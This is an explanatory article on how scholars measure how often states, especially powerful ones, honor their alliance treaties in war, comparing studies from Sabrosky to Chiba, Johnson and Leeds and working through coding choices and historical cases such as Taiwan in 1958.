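# How Often Powerful States Keep Their Treaties and Alliances

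## What counts as keeping a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. Most treaties deal with matters such as trade, borders, extradition or fishing. A smaller group, military alliances, contains promises about what the parties will do if war breaks out. Since 1980, political scientists have tried to count how often states keep those promises. A dependable count would also be useful outside the study of war, as a starting estimate of how far a weaker party can rely on a stronger one's promises.

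Estimates of how often states keep their alliance commitments in war vary widely. The earliest, published by Alan Sabrosky in 1980, was 27 percent, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found 74.5 percent, and *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) again found about 75 percent. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) found 50 percent. Most recently, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) found about two thirds. These studies cover somewhat different years, but they draw on much the same history, the interstate wars and written alliances since 1816.

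### Obligations and their triggers

An obligation is something a treaty requires a party to do or not do. Leeds and colleagues define an alliance as a written agreement in which at least two independent states promise to aid a partner in a military conflict, stay neutral, refrain from fighting one another, or consult in a crisis that might lead to war. Some of these promises are much harder to keep than others. A state can meet a duty to consult by sending a diplomat to a meeting, but it may lose an army meeting a duty to defend.

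A promise of aid applies only once a particular event occurs. Lawyers call that event the *casus foederis*, Latin for "the case of the treaty", and the parties can define it as narrowly as they like, for example as an attack by one named enemy or an attack in one region. But a promise not to attack applies from the day the treaty takes effect, so a party can break it at any time.

The 1971 war between India and Pakistan shows how much a treaty obligation depends on the conditions that trigger it. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a defense pact of 1954, but the United States had limited its duty under the pact to cases of communist aggression. Storm points out that SEATO therefore did not oblige the United States to defend Pakistan against India's attack. She also notes that a separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan did commit the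 United States to its defense in that war. Someone who looked only at SEATO would miss what may well have been a broken promise when the United States did not act.

Scholars call a war that triggers an alliance obligation a "performance opportunity" because only such a war shows whether the ally does what it promised.

### Breach, withdrawal and renegotiation

A state commits a breach when it fails to meet an obligation that is in force. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a ten-year non-aggression pact, which Germany breached by invading the Soviet Union in June 1941. The invasion was also an abrogation, the scholars' word for ending a treaty before its agreed term has run out, by violation or otherwise.

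Lawful withdrawal means leaving a treaty by a route that the treaty itself provides. The 1954 defense treaty between the United States and the Republic of China (Taiwan) allowed either party to end it on one year's notice. President Jimmy Carter gave notice at the end of 1978, and the treaty ended at the start of 1980. The United States broke no obligation, but Taiwan lost its treaty guarantee. A weaker party that wants protection therefore has reason to read a treaty's exit clause as carefully as its defense commitment.

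A powerful state may also keep a treaty in force but use its strength to change the terms. President Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the North American Free Trade Agreement, and in 2018 Canada and Mexico signed a replacement with new terms, which took effect in 2020. This was not a breach, because all three governments consented. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but most lawyers think that rule does not cover economic pressure. A state may also want to renegotiate without acting in bad faith. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a conference paper on why alliances end, attributes early termination to cases where cooperation proves more burdensome than a state expected, or its situation at home changes, and the original division of benefits no longer satisfies it.

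Some treaty promises are never tested. A 1960 treaty requires the United States to act if anyone makes an armed attack on territory that Japan administers. No state has made such an attack, so this wartime promise has been neither kept nor broken.

Some cases do not fit neatly under one of these descriptions. Italy had promised Austria-Hungary support under the Triple Alliance. In May 1915 it renounced the alliance, saying that Austria-Hungary had violated it first, and declared war on Austria-Hungary within weeks. Scholars who count the case have to decide whose reading of the treaty to accept, and so whether Italy breached it or was justified in leaving.

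### The rate as a fraction

Compliance means doing what a treaty or ruling requires, whether or not the treaty caused the behavior. A compliance rate is the number of obligations states met divided by the number of times they had to meet one. For alliances, scholars use a reliability rate, which is the number of promises honored divided by the number of times allies were called on to honor one. Deciding what to count in the numerator or the denominator takes judgment.

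The denominator of a compliance rate depends on which wars a study counts. The usual procedure, as Storm describes it, begins with a list of wars. The scholar checks which of the warring states had allies at the time, then reads the treaties to see whether the war triggered them. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. Their list therefore leaves out the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the attacker was not a state. Those attacks are the only event for which NATO members have ever invoked the alliance's collective defense clause.

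Scholars also have to decide what counts as one case. In 1969 Honduras and El Salvador fought a short war, the Football War, while the United States had defense commitments to both through the same regional treaties. The data count the war as two occasions for the United States to keep a promise, though it could not have fought for one ally without fighting against the other. Scholars must also choose between counting allies and counting alliances. If four members of a five-member alliance fight as promised and the fifth stays home, a count of allies records four promises kept and one broken, while a count of alliances requires a single verdict for the group. Chiba and colleagues produce estimates at both levels.

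Calculating how often states keep their promises requires a rule for what counts as keeping one. Leeds and colleagues, and later Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, treat a commitment as honored if the ally fought on its partner's side as promised, stayed neutral as promised, or fought alongside a partner to which it had promised only neutrality. They treat it as violated if the ally fought against its partner or failed to bring the aid it had promised. To decide whether an ally fought enough, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann use a threshold of 100 battle deaths or 1,000 troops. An ally that falls short of this is counted as violating its commitment, even if it sent weapons, lent bases or gave diplomatic support.

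A treaty may not make clear what an ally owes. Storm observes that nearly all the bilateral defense treaties of the United States require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying when, how or on what scale. She doubts that this wording amounts to a duty to use force.

Such choices can change the rate substantially even when the wars and the allies' behavior stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten states go to war, each with one ally, and four of the allies join the fighting. If keeping the treaty means joining the war, the rate is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. But if three of the six absent allies had promised only to stay neutral, and did, they kept their promises and the rate is 7 out of 10. If another absent ally had promised to help only in Europe, and its partner's war was in Asia, that case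 was never a performance opportunity and leaves the denominator. The rate is then 7 out of 9, or 78 percent.

### Henkin's claim, and the difference between compliance and effectiveness

The best-known statement about how often states obey international law is by the American international lawyer Louis Henkin. In *How Nations Behave* (1968), he wrote that nations, with few exceptions, respect nearly every principle of international law and "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". He reasoned from the way governments conduct their affairs and did not list obligations or count breaches. The second edition (1979) supported the argument with case studies, including the Suez crisis, the abduction of Adolf Eichmann and the American quarantine of Cuba.

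Lawyers have remained fond of the sentence. D'Amato, an international lawyer, wrote that if any one sentence about international law has stood the test of time, it is this one. Harold Koh, in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), called it a "hedged but optimistic description" and wrote that later empirical work seemed largely to have confirmed it.

Henkin's claim and the low alliance rates can both be true because they count different occasions. Henkin meant every obligation on every day, and on most days a state meets its obligations through ordinary conduct, such as leaving foreign embassies alone, respecting its neighbors' borders and letting foreign ships pass. Alliance rates count only the rare occasions when a promise has become hard to keep. A government could fit Henkin's claim and still desert an ally in every war that called for its help. Any simple count also gives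 a late report to a treaty secretariat the same weight as an invasion.

Koh added that scholars had generally avoided the question of why states obey when they do. That question separates compliance from effectiveness, which is the degree to which a treaty changes behavior or achieves its purpose. Switzerland belongs to the International Whaling Commission and complies fully with its ban on commercial whaling, but it has no coast and no whaling fleet, so the ban has changed nothing there. Some scholars suspect that much of the good record on treaties reflects compliance of this kind. Conversely, if a treaty requires a state to halve its pollution, and the state cuts it by 40 percent when it would otherwise have cut nothing, the state is in breach even though the treaty has worked rather well.

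Effectiveness and reliability can diverge in defense alliances. According to Storm, members usually want both to deter an attack and to win if deterrence fails. A promise of wartime aid comes due only after deterrence has failed, so an alliance that deters every attacker is as effective as it can be but adds nothing to the reliability rate.

### Measuring power

Testing whether strong states keep their promises less often than weak ones requires a way to identify strong states. Most of the research uses data from the Correlates of War project, an academic effort to record wars since 1816 and the states that fought them.

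The crudest measure of power is a list of major powers. In the Correlates of War's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), the file of major powers contains only the dates on which each state joined and left the group, with no score. Danilovic compared this list with its rivals in the appendix *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*. Scholars have generally looked for a mix of capabilities, reach beyond the home region, and recognized status. She found status the hardest to apply, because it can often be established only by watching how a state behaves afterwards. The lists differ only modestly. One has Japan as a major power by 1895, another only from 1905. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, dropped Britain and France after 1945, so a British promise to a small ally in 1960 counts as a major power's promise on the Correlates of War list but not on his.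 Danilovic's own historical survey produced a list almost identical to the standard one.

A list of major powers does not show how much power each state had, so the United States and France of 1950 fall in the same class. It also does not show where each state was powerful. Zeev Maoz's data separate regional powers from global ones because some states on the standard list, such as Austria-Hungary, were major powers only within Europe.

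The capability score gives a finer scale. The project calls it the Composite Indicator of National Capability and builds it from six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each quantity one adds up the figures for all states in a given year and works out the share that belongs to the state in question. The score is the average of the six shares:

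score = (share₁ + share₂ + share₃ + share₄ + share₅ + share₆) / 6

A state with 10 percent of the world total on every indicator would score 0.10. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022, and its compilers warn that the quality of the data varies greatly between countries and years. A single error can change a score substantially. In an earlier edition, a typing error in one of some 72,000 entries put the number of Russian military personnel in 2000 at 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correcting it lowered Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05.

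Even with sound figures, the score leaves out nuclear weapons, the quality of equipment and training, and the ability to move forces across an ocean. It also counts a ton of steel the same in 2020 as in 1900.

To compare two treaty partners, scholars combine their scores in a capability ratio. If one state scores 0.15 and the other 0.01, the stronger has fifteen times the capabilities of the weaker. Many studies instead use the stronger state's share of the pair's total, which here is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01), or about 94 percent. Two small neighbors with scores of 0.015 and 0.001 have the same ratio, although neither could threaten anyone far away. The ratio also omits how much each side cares about the outcome. Kenkel and Carroll report in the replication file for *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the ratio does barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes turn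 out. A study that finds no link between the ratio and broken promises may therefore have found only that the ratio measures power badly.

All three measures also leave out treaty partners that the project does not count as states. For years before 1920, it counts a political community as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and received diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The Cherokee Nation signed treaties with the United States but met neither condition, so it has no capability score and is not listed as a state in the data. Other records are needed to judge how well the United States kept its treaties with some of its weakest partners.

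## How scholars count kept alliances, 1816 to 1944

The earliest counts of kept alliances, published in 1980, were made without checking whether a war had brought an ally's promise into force, a step later scholars treat as essential. That omission explains much of the gap between the 1980 rate of about a quarter and the later rate of about three quarters.

### From a list of wars to a verdict

The list of wars usually comes from the Correlates of War project, which counts a conflict between states as an interstate war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The list therefore excludes crises that end without fighting. France had treaties promising to aid Czechoslovakia against Germany, but in September 1938 it agreed at Munich that Germany should take the Czechoslovak borderlands. Czechoslovakia gave way without a war, so wartime rates of kept alliances omit one of the best-known desertions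 of an ally.

Large wars supply far more cases than small ones. A war between two states with one ally each yields at most two cases, while a war among ten states with three allies each could yield thirty. The two world wars therefore weigh heavily in any count for 1816 to 1944. Cases from the same war are also not independent. In August 1914, for example, each government watched what the others did as it decided whether to fight.

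The scholars of 1980 could identify allies from an existing list, Small and Singer's *Formal Alliances, 1816-1965*. It recorded the members, duration and type of each formal alliance so that others could study what tends to accompany war. The types were defense pacts, pacts of neutrality or non-aggression, and ententes, which are agreements only to consult. The list showed which states were allies in a given year and roughly what kind of allies they were, but not which enemy or part of the world the promise covered.

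An alliance also has to be in force when the war begins, and it is sometimes debatable whether it was. Germany signed a ten-year non-aggression pact with Poland in January 1934. Hitler renounced it in April 1939 and invaded Poland in September. The invasion counts as a clear breach unless a scholar accepts the renunciation, in which case there is no treaty to score.

To decide whether a war triggered an alliance promise, scholars have to read the treaty, because knowing the type of alliance is not enough. In the alliance that Germany and Austria-Hungary signed in 1879, each promised to fight with its whole strength if Russia attacked the other. If some other state attacked, each owed only benevolent neutrality, unless Russia joined in.

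Finally, the scholar codes what the ally did, and the result can depend on the period considered. Romania had a secret alliance with Austria-Hungary when the First World War began. It stayed neutral for two years, then declared war on Austria-Hungary in August 1916. A scholar who considers only 1914 would code Romania as an ally that stayed out, while one who considers the whole war would code it as an ally that changed sides.

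### Counting allies who fought

Alan Sabrosky and, in the same year, Randolph Siverson and Joel King studied whether a state's ally joined the fighting on its side once the state was at war. Sabrosky found that allies did so in 27 percent of cases, and Siverson and King found 23 percent, according to Storm. Both studies covered the years from the end of the Napoleonic Wars to 1965.

Sabrosky also separated the allies who stayed out of a partner's war from those who fought for the other side. *Do alliances work?* (2012), an article on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, reports that he found 61 percent of allies stayed out and 12 percent fought against their partner. The rest, about one in four, helped.

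These authors wanted to know how wars grow. Sabrosky's chapter is titled "Interstate Alliances: Their Reliability and the Expansion of War", and Siverson and King examined which features of a state's alliances were associated with its taking part in wars. For that purpose it makes sense to count only allies who fought as having kept their alliances, since an ally who stays neutral does not enlarge the war, whatever its treaty required. But the resulting figure is a poor guide to whether governments keep their word, because it counts an ally that promised neutrality and stayed neutral as a failure.

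The low figure also conflicted with theories of why governments sign alliances. An alliance burdens a state from the start. Storm mentions lost autonomy, the expense of working with another state's forces, and damage to a state's reputation if it fails to comply. A government that expects to desert its partner has little reason to accept these burdens, so most governments that sign should intend to keep their commitments. If three in four allies stayed out of the war or changed sides, either the theory or the measurement was wrong. Leeds and colleagues gave this conflict as their reason for measuring reliability again.

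### Reading the promise

Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell asked whether an ally did what its treaty required in a given war, instead of whether it fought. They pointed out that many treaties limit the duty to fight to wars against a particular state or in a particular region, and that many do not require the parties to fight.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell needed data on the contents of treaties to answer their question, so they and Jeffrey Ritter built the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset. It first covered 1815 to 1944, and now covers alliances formed up to 2018. It records each promise in a treaty separately, so one alliance can be recorded as having a promise of defense against one enemy and a promise of neutrality toward others. Storm describes it as the most comprehensive dataset on military alliances. Its compilers release it in six versions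 with different units, one of which has a single entry for each alliance.

The change of question alters the verdict in several situations:

| What the ally had promised | What the ally did | Verdict if one asks "did it fight?" | Verdict if one reads the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid in this war | Fought alongside its partner | Kept | Kept |
| Aid in this war | Stayed out | Broken | Broken |
| Aid, but only in a different kind of war | Stayed out | Broken | Not counted |
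| Aid, but only in a different kind of war | Fought alongside its partner | Kept | Not counted |
| Neutrality | Stayed out | Broken | Kept |
| Any of these | Fought against its partner | Broken | Broken |

An ally that volunteers for a war its treaty does not cover gets credit under the old question but not the new one. Most of the revision's changes raise the rate, but not every doubtful case moves in the direction the theory predicts.

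Leeds and colleagues left out pacts that promise only consultation, since whether an ally fought does not show whether it consulted. Storm says they counted defense, offense and non-aggression pacts. In her 2003 article, Leeds counted neutrality pacts rather than non-aggression pacts. The two promises are tested by different wars. A war between Austria-Hungary and a third state would test an ally's promise to stay neutral, but only an attack by the ally on Austria-Hungary would break a promise of non-aggression.

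The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905 shows how the two methods differ. Japan began the war by attacking the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. At least three other states were allied with one side or the other, but none of them fought.

When Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Britain had been allied with Japan since 1902. If Japan fought one power over its interests in East Asia, Britain had to stay neutral and try to keep others from joining. If a second power joined the war against Japan, Britain had to fight. No second power joined, and Britain stayed neutral. France was allied with Russia, but owed it military aid only against an attack by Germany, or by Austria-Hungary with German support. China's secret 1896 treaty with Russia committed each to support the other with all its forces if Japan attacked Russian territory in East Asia, China or Korea. China declared itself neutral.

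Counting only whether the allies fought gives a score of zero out of three. Judging them by what their treaties required gives one out of two. Britain kept its promise, China appears to have broken its promise, and France drops out because the war did not trigger its duty. The judgment on China is open to argument, because Russia had occupied Manchuria in 1900 and had not withdrawn its troops as agreed. A scholar who thinks this released China from the treaty would drop China too, making the score one out of one. The same war can therefore support a rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent.

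### The result and its weak points

Reading treaties in this way gave Leeds and colleagues their rate of 74.5 percent. Sabrosky's percentages give a rough idea of how many cases must be reclassified to reach that rate. Out of every 100 of his cases, 27 allies fought alongside their partners, 61 stayed out and 12 fought against them. If none of the 61 had owed anything in the war concerned, dropping them all would leave 27 kept promises out of 39, or 69 percent. Reaching 74.5 percent from his cases therefore requires counting some of the allies who stayed out as having kept a promise. If none were dropped, about 48 of the 61 would have to count as kept promises.

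Comparing Sabrosky's rate of 27 percent directly with the 74.5 percent found by Leeds and colleagues mixes two effects, because the studies used different lists of alliances and covered different years. Sabrosky's count ran to 1965, while that of Leeds and colleagues ended in 1944. The difference in years may explain part of the gap, since *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* found that allies were much less reliable in the later part of a longer period.

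The higher rate also counts every kept promise as one success, however hard it was to keep. Britain kept its promise to Japan in 1904 by staying out of a distant war, as nearly every other state did without a treaty, while Germany kept its promise to Austria-Hungary in 1914 by fighting Russia, France and Britain.

Offensive pacts raise a related difficulty, because governments often sign them with a particular war in view. In April 1866 Italy promised to declare war on Austria if Prussia went to war with Austria within three months. Both were fighting Austria by the end of June. Italy kept its word, but less than three months had passed and it still wanted the Austrian province of Venetia. Its conduct is weak evidence of what an ally will do when called on twenty years after signing, when its government and enemies may have changed.

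Judging states by the exact terms of their treaties also favors governments that promise little. A state can add so many conditions to a defense pact that hardly any war will trigger it, and so have little chance of breaking it. The measure correctly counts this as keeping the pact, because the state never promised to fight in other wars. But the conditions matter to a weak state that wants to know how likely its allies are to join it in a war. The Strategist concluded that Australians should reread the terms of their defense treaty with the United States and discuss with Washington how each side interprets them.

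### Counting alliances or counting decisions

The 74.5 percent figure is a rate for alliances, but in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds set out to explain individual states' decisions to violate their treaties. A rate for alliances can differ from a rate for decisions even when both cover the same wars and conduct.

Scholars can count whole alliances or each ally's decision, and the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy shows how the results differ. When Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914, Germany fought beside it and Italy declared itself neutral. Scholars usually score Germany as having kept the treaty and Italy as not having kept it. Counting by alliance therefore gives one failure, while counting by decision gives one success and one failure.

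Italy's government denied breaking the Triple Alliance in 1914. Under the treaty, Italy had to fight if two or more great powers attacked a partner that had not directly provoked them. Italy argued that Austria-Hungary had begun the war by attacking Serbia, so this condition was not met. If one accepts that argument, Italy owed no military aid, and the alliance held in August 1914. Italy's declaration of war on Austria-Hungary the following May is much harder to defend. The treaty of 1879 also bound Germany to Austria-Hungary, so a scholar who entered each treaty as a separate case would count Germany's single decision to fight twice.

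The share of alliances counted as honored depends on how many members they have, even if all states are equally reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that each ally has an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do, and that an alliance counts as honored only if all its members perform. With one ally to help, the alliance is honored 80 percent of the time. With two allies the rate falls to 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), and with four to about 41 percent (0.8⁴). Yet a state in the five-member alliance would receive help from at least one ally in more than 99 wars out of 100. The 41 percent rate therefore would not show that members of large alliances are untrustworthy.

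The rate for decisions is more useful to a state with one strong protector, because that state depends on only one decision. In a two-member alliance, both ways of counting produce the same result. The rate for alliances matters more to a state whose defense plan fails unless every partner arrives.

### A model of broken promises

A rate says how often states broke their promises, but not which states were more likely to do so. Leeds addressed the second question with a logit model, a standard statistical method for outcomes that either happen or do not. Each state's decision to honor or violate a commitment is one observation. The outcome is 1 if the state violated its commitment and 0 if it honored it. The model gives the probability of a violation as

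probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes the state, the treaty or the time since signing. For example, x might be 1 if the state was a major power and 0 if it was not. Each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. A positive coefficient means violations were more likely where x was higher, with the other factors in the model held constant. Unlike a straight line, the formula keeps the probability between 0 and 1 for any value of z.

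The coefficients describe changes in the odds of a violation, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Leeds found that states failed to honor about 25 percent of commitments, so the odds of a violation were about 1 to 3, or 0.33. A factor with a coefficient of 0.69 would double the odds, because e^0.69 is about 2. For a state that started at the average, the odds would rise to about 0.67, and the probability of a violation would rise from 25 percent to 40 percent. Doubling the odds therefore does not double the probability, which matters when using such results to make forecasts.

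Leeds began with the argument that governments sign alliances they expect to honor, in which case violations would need a special explanation. She proposed that some states lose less than others by breaking their word, and that some had changed since they signed. To test the first explanation, she looked at whether the state was a democracy and whether it was a major power. To test the second, she looked at shifts in the state's power and in how it made policy. Her results supported both.

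Only about a quarter of the commitments ended in violation, which limits how much the model can establish, because the precision of its estimates depends more on the number of violations than on the number of commitments. Under a common rule of thumb, which statisticians dispute, a logit model needs about ten occurrences of the rarer outcome for each factor. By that standard, a model with four factors needs about 40 violations, or about 160 commitments at a violation rate of 25 percent. When violations are few, recoding a handful of arguable cases, such as Italy in 1914, could shift a coefficient noticeably. Leeds's references include work by the statistician Daryl Pregibon on finding single observations with an unusually large influence on a model of this kind.

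Decisions from the same war pose a separate difficulty because the ordinary method of calculating uncertainty assumes that each observation adds independent information. If several allies stayed out of one war because they all thought the attacked state was already lost, their decisions add less information than the same number of decisions in unrelated wars. Leeds also cites a paper by William Rogers on calculating standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, for observations that come in groups. Rogers's method changes only the standard errors, not the coefficients, and usually increases them when members of a group behave alike.

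## Why the rate is lower after 1945

The 74.5 percent figure comes from a count that stopped in 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, and the rate fell to 50 percent for all promises and 41 percent for defense pacts. States must therefore have kept other kinds of promises, such as neutrality, more than half the time.

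### The size of the drop

Figures in Storm imply that the rate at which states kept their defense pacts fell from about 61 percent before 1945 to 14 percent afterward. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found 59 performance opportunities from 1816 to 1944 and 43 from 1945 to 2003. The overall rate of 41.18 percent corresponds to 42 kept promises out of these 102. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95 percent, which corresponds to 6 out of 43 and so fits the postwar cases alone. That leaves 36 kept promises out of 59 before 1945.

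Storm also lists the postwar cases individually, with 44 entries instead of 43 and six marked as honored. One of the six, the February 1945 agreement in which the Soviet Union promised Britain and the United States that it would enter the war against Japan, contained no promise of defense. Without it, five of the 43 were honored, or 12 percent. The discrepancy is too small to affect the size of the drop.

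Another count is consistent with this. In an unpublished 2003 conference paper that Storm mentions, Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay found that allies fought alongside their partners 52 percent of the time between 1816 and 1991.

### Twenty wars, 44 verdicts

The 44 postwar entries come from only 20 wars. The Six-Day War of 1967 accounts for six of them and the Sinai war of 1956 for another four. In 15 of the 20 wars, no alliance on the list counts as honored.

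The Arab League appears seven times, more often than any other alliance, and all seven entries are violations, running from the Sinai war to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. One alliance with only violations can lower the rate considerably in a small sample, but leaving out the League raises it only to 6 out of 37, or 16 percent, and to 5 out of 36, or 14 percent, for defense pacts alone.

The number of members makes more difference. Five of the 22 entries on alliances of two states count as honored, or 23 percent. Only one of the 22 entries on alliances of three or more states counts as honored, and that entry is the agreement about Japan, which is not a defense pact.

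Part of this result comes from the way Berkemeier and Fuhrmann score large alliances. ANZUS, the 1951 treaty among Australia, New Zealand and the United States, counts as violated in the Korean War, although Australia fought there, because one member, New Zealand, was missing from their source for who took part in each war. New Zealand had sent troops, and Storm points out that a later edition of the source lists it, so the verdict should change to honored.

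The same thing seems to have happened to the pact of Egypt, Jordan and Iraq in 1967. Jordan fought and lost the West Bank, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann judged that Iraq had not done its part, and the pact counts as violated. This rule is severe for a body the size of the Arab League. If each of 20 other members kept its word 80 percent of the time, as in the invented example, all of them would turn up about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰).

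In eight entries, the states at war with each other belonged to the same alliance. Three are treaties that covered both sides of the Football War, two are treaties that covered both Armenia and Azerbaijan, and one is the Arab League when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The other two are the Warsaw Pact and a bilateral treaty, both of which the Soviet Union broke when its army crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Under these rules, an alliance can hardly count as honored once one member attacks another. That result seems right in the Hungarian case, because a major power invaded an ally it had promised to defend.

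Other entries on the list are harder to accept. In July 1961 Tunisia besieged a naval base that France had kept there after independence. France broke the siege within days. The Central African Republic, Chad, Congo, Gabon and Madagascar had been independent for about a year and barely had armies, yet three entries record them as failing to defend France. Their treaties also probably did not require them to help in Tunisia. Sudan is listed for failing to help Uganda in 1978, although Uganda had started that war by invading Tanzania.

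### The United States at zero out of five

Storm wrote her review because these data implied, surprisingly, that the United States had kept none of its alliance commitments since 1945. Ten of the 44 entries involve American alliances, and she checked whether the United States owed anything in each. It was the member owed help in the Korean War entries and in an entry for a 1945 treaty with Latin American states. The agreement about Japan bound only the Soviet Union, and the American duty under SEATO covered only communist aggression. The other five entries are all violations: Taiwan in 1954–55 and 1958, the Football War twice, and Pakistan in 1971.

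The first Taiwan crisis began in September 1954, when Communist China shelled islands near the mainland coast held by Taiwan's Nationalist government. The United States signed a defense treaty with Taiwan in December, and it took effect the following March, about two months before the shelling stopped. *What Allies Want*, a study of loyalty between allies, reports that several other American allies thought support for Taiwan raised the risk of a war they did not want, and that they tried to restrain Washington. If the United States had fought, it would have had a better score for keeping its alliances, but it would have alarmed many of the governments that relied on it.

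The Rio Treaty, one of the two treaties in the Football War case, required members to call on warring American states to stop fighting and return to their previous positions. The Organization of American States arranged a ceasefire after about four days and then pressed El Salvador to withdraw its troops from Honduras. The United States took part in that effort, which looks like compliance under the text of the Rio Treaty, but the data record two violations.

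Pakistan in 1971 is the most likely of the five cases to be a broken promise, though the United States had a defense. In the 1959 agreement, it promised to respond to aggression with action that both governments agreed on and that Congress had envisaged in a 1957 resolution. That resolution concerned aggression by countries under communist control, which did not include India. President Richard Nixon sent an aircraft carrier group to the Bay of Bengal, but the United States did not fight.

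The method also gives the United States no credit for defending states it had not promised to defend. It had no defense treaty with South Korea in 1950 or with Kuwait in 1990. South Vietnam was not a member of SEATO, although a protocol extended the pact's protection to it. These wars do not belong in a count of kept promises, but without them only five cases remain. That is too few to estimate American reliability well, whether the result is zero out of five or any other figure.

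### The Taiwan Strait in 1958

The second Taiwan crisis shows how much a verdict can depend on the threshold for taking part in a war. On August 23, 1958, Communist artillery opened fire on Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups near the mainland. Over the next six weeks it fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen and for a time cut off its supplies. Storm reports that 489 Nationalist soldiers died in the bombardment, slightly fewer than the 500 battle deaths needed to be listed as a war. The crisis counts as a war only because of further deaths at sea, in the air or on the Communist side.

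It was unclear whether the treaty covered Kinmen and Matsu. It named Taiwan and the Pescadores, a nearby island group, and left other territory to later agreement. In 1955 Congress had authorized the president to protect "related positions" if he judged this necessary for the defense of Taiwan, but had not required him to do so. By August 1958 the Nationalists had moved a third of their forces to Kinmen and Matsu, so losing the islands might have brought down their government. Storm concludes that the United States did have a duty to defend the islands. If so, the Nationalists had expanded the American commitment by moving their troops there.

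The United States had tried to avoid being drawn in like this. President Dwight Eisenhower, under whom the country joined more than a third of its postwar defense alliances, was wary of firm commitments abroad. The treaty with Taiwan used the usual open-ended American wording. Storm describes this vagueness as deliberate, meant to discourage both Beijing and Taipei from starting a war. Legal opinion is divided on whether the treaty created a duty to use force. Storm concludes that it created a moral and reputational duty, and possibly a legal one.

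The United States did a great deal to help Taiwan. It gave the Nationalists air-to-air missiles, which helped them win the air battles, and artillery that could fire nuclear shells. It enlarged its Seventh Fleet to five aircraft carriers, three cruisers and 41 destroyers and destroyer escorts. American warships escorted supply convoys through international waters, under orders to fire only if provoked. On August 24 the destroyer *Hopewell* went to the aid of a Nationalist landing ship under attack by Communist torpedo boats, which turned away without firing at the *Hopewell*. Storm, drawing on Morton Halperin's history of the crisis, adds that Eisenhower was prepared to use nuclear weapons. Beijing declared a ceasefire on October 6, on condition that the escorts stop. It later resumed shelling, but only on odd-numbered days.

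The crews of five carriers alone far exceeded the 1,000-troop threshold for taking part in a war. If escorting convoys in a war zone counts as contributing troops, the United States took part and kept its promise. Calling this a violation therefore assumes that forces that never opened fire do not count.

Storm would count support short of war as keeping an alliance, at least where it achieves the alliance's purpose. Taiwan kept its islands, and she thinks fighting had become unnecessary. That is a reasonable reading of 1958, but as a general rule it makes the verdict depend partly on the enemy, who decides whether the first measures are enough. If the torpedo boats had fired on the *Hopewell*, the United States would have had to choose between fighting and backing down, and only that choice would have shown how reliable its promise was. A weaker ally cares most about that choice, and the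 crisis ended before Washington had to make it.

### How far corrections raise the rate

Changing the most doubtful postwar verdicts in the allies' favor gives a rough upper limit on how much of the drop comes from how the cases were coded. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the postwar list | Honored | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 44 | 14% |
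| Leave out the Arab League | 6 | 37 | 16% |
| Leave out the seven other cases in which members of one alliance fought each other | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Leave out France's allies in 1961 and Sudan in 1978 | 6 | 26 | 23% |
| Count ANZUS in Korea and the United States in 1958 as honoring their promises | 8 | 26 | 31% |

Even 31 percent is about half the prewar rate of 61 percent, and the prewar cases have not had the same favorable treatment. Some corrections also lower the postwar rate. Seven of the 26 remaining cases, from the Second World War, Korea and the first Taiwan crisis, concern treaties signed after the war in question had begun. China and the Soviet Union, for example, signed theirs on August 14, 1945, days after Soviet troops had attacked the Japanese in Manchuria. Such treaties are a weak test because the signatories were promising to do what they were already doing. Without these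 seven cases the rate is 4 out of 19, or 21 percent.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, by Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds (*International Security*, November 2025), is the newest count and finds a much smaller problem than earlier ones. It uses updated data and alternative coding rules, and puts the overall reliability rate over two centuries at about two thirds. Reliability was still lower after the Second World War, particularly among multilateral alliances, but the paper traces the low multilateral figure to a small number of closely related cases.

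Such a high overall rate is hard to reconcile with a postwar rate of 14 percent. Suppose the new count had the same balance of cases as Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's, 59 before 1945 and 43 after, and that 74.5 percent of the earlier promises were kept. An overall rate of two thirds would then imply that about 56 percent of the postwar promises were kept. The real balance may be different, but the example shows that the two studies must differ on far more than the Arab League. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, even alliances of two states had a low rate after 1945.

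### Which explanations survive

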